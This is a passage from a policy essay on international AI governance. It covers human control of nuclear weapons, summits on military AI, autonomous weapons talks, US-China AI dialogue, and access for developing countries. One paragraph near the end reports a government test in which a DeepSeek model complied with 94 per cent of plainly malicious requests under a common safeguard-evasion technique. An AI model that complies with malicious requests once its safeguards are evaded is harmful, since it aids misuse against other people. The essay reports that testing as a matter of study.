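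The lack of a paragraph on benefits therefore seems too small a reason to vote against the resolution. The three governments probably also disliked having the Assembly supervise their nuclear policy. They had worded the promise in the 2022 paper themselves, whereas the resolution is a demand from states that mostly have no nuclear weapons. It also calls for published doctrine and treats human control as a stopgap until nuclear weapons are gone. In the same statement, France explained why the three had not supported several other disarmament texts, one of them partly because of how it described alliances that rely on nuclear weapons.

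Russia was more explicit about who should discuss the subject. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), the Russian delegate said that talks should take place primarily among states with nuclear weapons and should not separate AI from wider strategic stability. He also called the draft premature because governments had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant. He was right about the definitions, but Russia's 2026 statement about the decisive role of human judgement does not define its terms either.

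At the same meeting, China spoke only about a Japanese disarmament text. It objected to uniform standards of nuclear transparency and said countries should choose their own measures. The AI resolution asks nuclear powers to publish their doctrine, so the same objection would explain China's abstention.

Egypt voted in favour but complained that Mexico had made the draft much less ambitious in order to win over the nuclear powers, which still did not support it. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) also describes the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states as one of the draft's main limits.

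All three Western powers felt they had to restate the commitment while voting against the resolution. Finnemore and Sikkink look for norms in how governments justify themselves, and by that test the vote does not show that the norm is weak. The three powers accept the rule but deny that the Assembly may hold them to it.

### The summits on responsible military AI

The wider norm that armed forces should use AI responsibly has a summit series separate from the one that began at Bletchley Park. The Netherlands hosted the first meeting in The Hague in February 2023. About sixty countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its "call to action", but Russia did not attend.

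The United States used the occasion to launch a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Countries that endorse it say they will keep military AI within international law, train the people who use it, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems throughout their life and be able to switch off any system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version included the three allies' sentence on nuclear weapons, but the revised version of November 2023 dropped it, probably because it meant little to the many countries without nuclear weapons whose endorsement Washington wanted. Nearly sixty countries endorsed the Declaration, but China and Russia did not.

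That October, China set out its position in its own Global AI Governance Initiative, which asks all countries, and major ones in particular, to be prudent and responsible with military AI. The Initiative contains nothing as specific as the Declaration's duties to test systems and be able to switch them off.

The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced the Blueprint. The Future of Life Institute (2025) counts sixty signatories, including the United States, Britain and France. Only 35 of the 85 countries present in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026 endorsed the final text, and neither the United States nor China was among them. Kenya is due to host the next meeting in April 2027.

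| Text | States in favour | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Nearly 60 | Yes | No |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| UN resolution on military AI, December 2024 | 159 | Yes | Yes |
| UN resolution on military AI, December 2025 | 167 | No | Yes |
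| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164 | No | Abstained |
| Final text, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 | No | No |

The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two summits, also led the 2024 General Assembly resolution on military AI, a clear case of two governments carrying a norm from one venue to another. The norm gained more than a hundred supporters, but the UN text required much less of them than the summit texts did. The main practical step in the 2025 version of the resolution is a few days of informal talks in Geneva.

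The United States still voted against that version, after supporting its predecessor a year earlier. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, connects the change to President Trump's aim of winning a race for global dominance in AI. The United States' *Explanation of vote* rejects "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI" and calls them a violation of national sovereignty. The American delegation also said it welcomed engagement on military AI outside the UN, but three months later the United States did not endorse the text of the A Coruña summit, which was held outside the UN.

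China has done nearly the opposite. Since 2023 it has supported the Assembly's resolutions on military AI but not the summits' more detailed texts. This fits its stated preference for the UN. It also means China has accepted the versions that are least demanding for its armed forces.

### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, are a harder test of the norm of human control because armies already want them. Governments have discussed them since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one government can block a decision. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty by 2026.

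On 21 November 2026 the members agreed instead to start developing rules. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Arab News, 2026) reports that they set 2028 as the target and that Russian opposition left the agreement weaker than human rights groups had wanted. The members did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. Russia and the United States have long opposed a binding instrument, and both voted against the Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2025.

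China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. But in a 2022 paper it defined the unacceptable kind so narrowly that a ban would cover very little, and few armed forces would want the weapons it did cover. Among other criteria, such a weapon would have to be both impossible to stop once launched and able to learn and expand its own abilities in ways its makers had not expected.

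The United States promises to keep a human in the loop for nuclear weapons in all cases, but it has no such rule for other weapons. For those, a Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can allow a weapon to choose its own targets once a commander has decided to use it. Keeping a president in charge of nuclear weapons has almost no military disadvantage, but requiring a person to approve each drone strike would make a drone useless once it lost its radio link.

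### American and Chinese talks

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, which Biden and Xi had agreed to the previous November. The American delegation raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions on its technology. They issued no joint statement and set no date for a second round, and the Lima statement followed six months later.

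| Date | Meeting | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | Officials, Geneva | An exchange of views |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi, Lima | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi, Beijing | Agreement to hold a dialogue on AI |
| September 2026 | Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, New York | AI discussed within the trade talks |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi, Washington | A standing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
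| November 2026 | Trump and Xi, Shenzhen (planned) | Further work on the dialogue |

The two sides described the Beijing agreement differently at first. China announced an intergovernmental dialogue, while the United States had issued no similar statement when CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, talked of a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". The two governments plausibly share this concern, since a terrorist group with an advanced model would threaten both.

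China's commerce ministry called the September session in New York the first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first within the trade talks, but diplomats and security officials had already held talks on AI in Geneva. The treasury secretary and a vice premier responsible for trade now oversee the subject. They have more political influence than the Geneva officials, but a quarrel over tariffs could more easily interrupt their work on AI. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026) reports that they used the session to discuss a communication channel for AI concerns.

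That week's state visit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Instead, the two governments published parallel accounts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The quoted sentences match almost word for word, except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese government writes "AI". Here "Super Intelligence" is only President Trump's preferred name for AI, so the two texts mean the same thing.

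Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in Shenzhen for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). That phrase is the closest the 2026 talks have come to the Lima statement, and it resembles Xi's demand that AI always remain under human control. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

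The incident channel is the most practical result so far, but much about it is still unclear. Just before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. A channel may also go unused. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

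### Whether rivals agree more easily than forums do

The events of autumn 2024 suggest that two rivals can agree on a principle that a larger forum cannot get them both to accept. In Seoul, about sixty governments endorsed a sentence about human control of nuclear weapons, but China declined to join them. Two months later in Lima, China accepted a similar sentence in a joint statement with the United States. When the UN General Assembly voted on the principle a year after that, quoting the joint statement, no nuclear power voted in favor, including China and the United States.

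Two leaders can agree on one sentence and leave out everything else, while a UN draft also has to satisfy countries that want disarmament. Each leader also gets something from the other in return, whereas the General Assembly's demands require concessions from the nuclear powers but mostly not from the states that vote for them.

The United States and China agreed on less in Lima than the Seoul summit did. The Seoul text covers the information that leads up to a nuclear decision, where AI is most likely to do harm, and the Lima text does not. The Seoul summit also included Pakistan, a nuclear power that no American-Chinese deal would have bound. The venues also reinforced each other. Mexico could quote the Lima statement, and the resolution keeps the two presidents' promise on the UN's agenda, when they could otherwise have let it drop.

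Shared fear is not enough to produce an agreement either. The American and Chinese governments feared nuclear war as much in Geneva in May 2024 as in Lima that November, yet only the Lima meeting produced a statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Both governments also fear terrorists with powerful AI models, but by November 2026 they had not published a common rule about releasing such models.

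The nuclear commitment is easy to accept because it requires each government only to keep a power that its leader already wants to keep, needs no inspectors, and costs no company any sales. A promise to test frontier models before release, or to hold back dangerous ones, has none of these advantages. The Lima statement is therefore weak evidence of how easily the two countries could agree on frontier safety.

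The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises could take the easier step of issuing a joint statement about keeping people in control of nuclear weapons. In January 2022 they jointly affirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. All five have since made separate statements about human control, but not a joint one.

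## Capacity building and access: a norm that moved the other way

Unlike the nuclear commitment, which covers what governments must keep under human control, the norm on access concerns what richer countries should share. It came from developing countries, which have long pressed for it. In its full form, the leading AI powers owe everyone else access to skills, computing power and models. In its milder form, wider access is only desirable. Governments have given access more attention at each AI summit, but only the milder form has reached the summits. China has championed the cause since 2023, but the evidence that the norm reached the summits through China is weak.

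### An old demand

In 1974 developing countries used their majority in the UN General Assembly to call for a New International Economic Order, which included access to modern science and technology. UNESCO's members applied the idea to AI in 2021, when they recommended that states contribute expertise, money, data and infrastructure to AI projects for poorer countries. Two years later, China's Global AI Governance Initiative called for assisting developing countries and closing the gap in AI.

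Regional texts appeared at about the same time. Latin American and Caribbean governments agreed on the Santiago Declaration in October 2023, six days after Xi Jinping announced the Initiative, which was too soon to be a response. The declaration deals more with ethics and the region's voice than with transfers from rich countries. The African Union's continental AI strategy, which ministers endorsed in July 2024, is closer to the access norm because it covers computing power, data and skills.

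Two months after the African plan, China's foreign minister announced an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All at a UN meeting in September 2024 (Wang, 2024, *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*). Its ten actions cover infrastructure, industry, training, data and safety. The only promise with both a number and a date was to hold ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025. On safety, China offered to share its practices in testing, evaluating and certifying AI. In the AI Ethics and Governance Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Capacity-Building Action Plan For Good and For All* (2024), Zeng Yi called safety governance a vital part of capacity building.

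The plan's title also had precedents. G20 leaders had used "for good and for all" in a heading about AI in their September 2023 declaration, which India negotiated as chair and China endorsed. The UN's telecommunications agency had been using "AI for Good" since 2017.

China added organisation and a sharper political argument. Wang told the UN meeting that AI must not become a tool for "maintaining hegemony", and two years later Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, warned against "new historical injustice in AI". The word "injustice" implies that somebody owes something, but neither speaker accepted a duty that others could hold China to. Xi presented China's help as a public good it provides to the world, and Wang mostly listed what China was "ready" to do.

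### Access at the four summits

Over time, the summit texts have given more attention to access and less to safety. The last column shows how many times each main declaration refers to AI safety, according to *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026).

| Summit | What governments wrote about access | References to AI safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | A sentence welcoming policies that help developing countries build capacity | 15 |
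| Seoul, 2024 | A phrase in the leaders' text; a section on inclusivity in the ministers' | 14 |
| Paris, 2025 | First in the list of priorities; a platform for public-interest AI | 6 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | First of seven themes, and part of most of the others | 0 |

Access was therefore on the agenda from the start. During the Bletchley summit, Britain also announced an £80 million programme with Canada, the Gates Foundation and others to support AI for development, beginning in Africa.

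The New Delhi meeting produced several specific outputs on access:

- **A Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI**, which promotes access to basic AI resources and support for local innovation.
- **MAITRI**, a platform to connect governments and researchers with computing power, data and models.
- **The Global AI Impact Commons**, a collection of AI projects that have already worked, with details of what each one needs. One entry covers Adalat AI, a tool for Indian courtrooms that its makers are now piloting in Africa.
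- **Company commitments**, in which 13 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and India's Sarvam AI, promised to publish aggregated data on how people use their systems and to test them better in neglected languages.

The declaration commits governments to little. In the official text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), they "take note of" these and similar initiatives six times and name no donor, sum or deadline. The ministry's list of endorsers has grown to 90 countries, the EU and one UN fund. Singh and colleagues report that only 25 countries and organisations endorsed the charter, so support for access was nearly three-quarters lower when it required signing a separate document, even though that document was also voluntary.

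### Why the summits took it up

If the summits had borrowed the norm from China, their texts should contain some distinctive Chinese wording, but in the clearest match the summit wording came first. Xi called in 2026 for countries to "bridge the AI and digital divides". The Seoul leaders' declaration, in the UK government's copy, had used almost the same words in May 2024, and the American-led UN resolution had used a close variant that March. Both texts are older than China's UN resolution on capacity building and its action plan.

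Ideas could also have passed through diplomatic contacts. In December 2024 China and Zambia set up a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building at the UN, and Lingua Sinica reports that more than 80 countries attended the first meeting. France took part in a later one, according to the China Association for Science and Technology's *AI capacity-building event hosted by China and Zambia at UN* (2025), but that was in May 2025, three months after the Paris summit. In New Delhi, where access mattered most, Chinese participation was "almost nonexistent" because of the New Year holiday, a participant says in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*. Chinese diplomats could still have commented on drafts beforehand.

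The hosts' influence explains the texts better. *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?* (Singh and Garg, 2026) traces the charter and MAITRI to India's public digital systems, including its Aadhaar identity scheme and UPI payments network. Garg, an Indian official, chaired the working group of more than 30 countries that produced them. He has reason to stress their Indian origins, but the record supports him. India had promoted digital public infrastructure as G20 chair in 2023, and in December 2025 its Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser argued for treating computing power, data and models as shared resources. The norm thus moved from developing countries into the summit series when one of them became the host.

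Competition for partners explains the offers of help better than it explains the declarations. China proposed WAICO in July 2025, five months before the United States launched the American-led Pax Silica partnership. That order doesn't fit the view, reported by Fortune (2026), that WAICO is China's answer to Pax Silica. But each side knew what the other was doing by the summer of 2026, when they made their largest offers within a month of each other. American officials also say openly that they want market share. India's World quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, telling the New Delhi summit, "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack".

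### What is on offer

The Chinese government mostly offers help with using AI, while the American government, through Pax Silica, offers a place in the supply chain that produces it.

| Offer | What partners would get | Stated size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese training, July 2026 | Courses and seminars | 5,000 places over five years |
| Chinese application centres, July 2026 | Joint centres with six regional groups | No budget given |
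| MAZU, July 2026 | A Chinese AI system for weather warnings | 30 countries |
| Chinese open models | Model weights to download and adapt | Unlimited copies |
| Pax Fund, July 2026 | A platform to speed up shipments of chips and minerals | Three agreements of $1 million to $50 million |
| AI Opportunity statement, June 2026 | A shared pro-growth approach to AI policy | None |

Pax Silica began as a non-binding declaration on securing supplies of semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Tanner and colleagues report that ten partners joined at its second summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, bringing the total to 24. None of the ten is African. The United States and 34 other countries also signed the AI Opportunity statement at the summit. The Pax Fund's first project is a pilot with Panama's ports and customs authorities, which may help Panama but does little for a university in Malawi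 that cannot afford computing time.

China also published a cooperation plan in Shanghai covering eight areas. According to Global Times' *China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development* (2026), it calls for "more inclusive intelligent computing services". An adviser to China's industry ministry took this to mean services for developing countries. The newspaper gives no quantity or price for these services. Developers have already released China's open models, so those models do not depend on such a plan.

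Neither power has proposed a large common fund. At the New Delhi summit, António Guterres called for one, with a target of $3 billion, to provide skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. Singh and colleagues put the AI investments announced around the same summit at more than $200 billion, so his target is about 1.5 per cent of that. Cai and Guan recommend a multilateral financing window for capacity building. Stauffacher's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026), written for the Geneva-based ICT4Peace Foundation, calls for development banks to finance energy, connectivity, computing and skills together, because donated hardware is useless without power and engineers.

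A first step may cost little. Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* reports an estimate, presented in New Delhi, that Africa needs 2.5 million hours of processing on AI chips a year and has about 5 per cent of that. Fewer than 300 chips running continuously would meet the whole need, whereas India was aiming for 100,000 chips by the end of 2026. The estimate is so low that it presumably covers only a narrow group of researchers and start-ups, but if it is even roughly right for them, money is not the main obstacle.

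### What has arrived

China has offered only modest official training so far. It held its first AI capacity-building workshop in September 2024, shortly before Wang promised ten events by the end of 2025. The next two numbered workshops took place in May and October 2025. According to Yao et al., 38 people from 21 countries attended the October workshop. An Egyptian official there, quoted in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Workshop on AI capacity building held in Shanghai* (2025), called three workshops in little more than a year "remarkably fast". But China met its target of ten only if it counted other seminars.

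A two-week course in April 2026 had 21 participants from 12 countries, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *CGAIG Supported the Successful Hosting of the International Training Program* (2026). The new pledge of 5,000 places comes to 1,000 a year. With classes of 21 to 38 people, China would have to run between 26 and 48 courses every year. That is feasible for a country with so many universities, but it would be a big increase. The pledge would provide only seven or eight places a year for each member of the Group of 77.

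The Group of Friends has produced few publicly visible results. Its May 2026 meeting drew more than 120 representatives of over 50 countries and organisations, down from over 80 countries at the first meeting, and participants were still hoping for "practical measures", according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026).

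Chinese companies have delivered much more. Yao et al. report that by February 2026 Alibaba's Qwen models had been downloaded more than a billion times from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and people had built over 200,000 versions of them. Many downloads come from rich countries or automated systems, so local models built on Qwen are better evidence of benefit. A Ugandan team used Qwen to build Sunflower, which covers 31 Ugandan languages, and Singapore's national programme replaced Meta's Llama with Qwen in its model for Southeast Asia. Huawei has agreed to train 20,000 young Peruvians, four times the number in Xi's pledge to the entire developing world.

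The US State Department invited applications for the Pax Fund on 1 July 2026, so there has been little time for results. India's New Delhi platforms are also new. Singh and colleagues warn that the Impact Commons needs permanent staff and money, and suggest that it include failed projects as well as successes. India has also had trouble spending at home. According to India's World, the country used only ₹3.79 billion of the ₹20 billion it had set aside for AI in the year to March 2026.

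### Whether access crowds out safety

References to AI safety in the summit declarations fell from 15 to none as access became the main subject, and critics of the access agenda can point to that decline. But one text can cover both. The ministers' statement from the AI Seoul Summit has a section on inclusivity as well as the series' most detailed language on severe risk. India first chose "Safe and Trusted AI" as a theme, according to a background note from IndiaAI, the government's AI programme, but the declaration changed it to "Secure and Trusted AI". A working group also proposed an "AI Safety Commons", and the declaration welcomed a "Trusted AI Commons". Helping poorer countries required neither change, and American dislike of the word "safety" is a likelier reason for them.

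Open models give the critics a stronger argument. The Singapore Consensus estimates that they trail the best closed models by only 3 to 12 months, and the UN's scientific panel rates a developer's ability to prevent misuse after release as almost nil. In 2025 the American government's testing centre found that the most secure DeepSeek model it tested complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests under a common technique for evading safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models it tested. The centre belongs to a government that wants DeepSeek to lose customers, but outsiders can repeat the tests because the weights are public. However, the tests measure compliance, and a compliant model is a severe danger only if it also has dangerous knowledge or skills.

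Supporters of access reply that governments cannot enforce rules they lack the means to check. The UN panel found that most governments lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Supporters also doubt that countries will accept rules that shut them out. Stauffacher argues that no binding agreement on extreme risks will win broad support unless access is part of the same bargain. He cites as a precedent the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most states gave up nuclear weapons and the nuclear powers promised to share peaceful technology. He adds that many developing countries think the nuclear powers did not keep that promise, so any promise about AI would need early funding to be credible.

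The nuclear record supports both sides. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory, so a large developing country can stay outside a safety regime that divides the world into haves and have-nots. But sharing nuclear technology also spread a dangerous capability when India used a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974.

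The claim that developing countries will refuse safety rules without access is untested for AI. Several of them endorsed the warnings at Bletchley and in Seoul without receiving any large transfer in return, but those texts did not require them to give anything up. A binding limit on open models would be a heavy burden on them, because many of their developers now build on Qwen or DeepSeek.

Much of the access agenda creates little risk of catastrophe, because training officials, collecting data in local languages and paying for modest amounts of computing power do not give anyone a frontier model. The conflict is over model weights. A developer that offers access through its own servers instead can watch for misuse and cut users off. But the same control makes the service unreliable for foreigners. In June 2026, the US government briefly restricted their access to two Anthropic models. Because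 nobody can take back weights once they are released, governments that fear another cut-off have good reason to want them, and safety researchers worry about releasing them.

Stauffacher would apply binding rules only to models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train and have shown capabilities well beyond those of earlier models. Most open models could still spread freely. He would apply the same obligations to open and closed models that meet both conditions, but does not say whether anyone could openly release such a model.

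Help with testing would serve both agendas. China offered it in its 2024 plan, but Yao et al. list the subjects of the October 2025 workshop as development, governance, ethics, industry and education, and don't mention testing for severe risks. A China-ASEAN AI Safety Network, which ministers have agreed to promote, is more promising. It would cover safety assessments, early warning of model risks and coordinated emergency response. Most of its Southeast Asian members build on other countries' models and need some way to check them.
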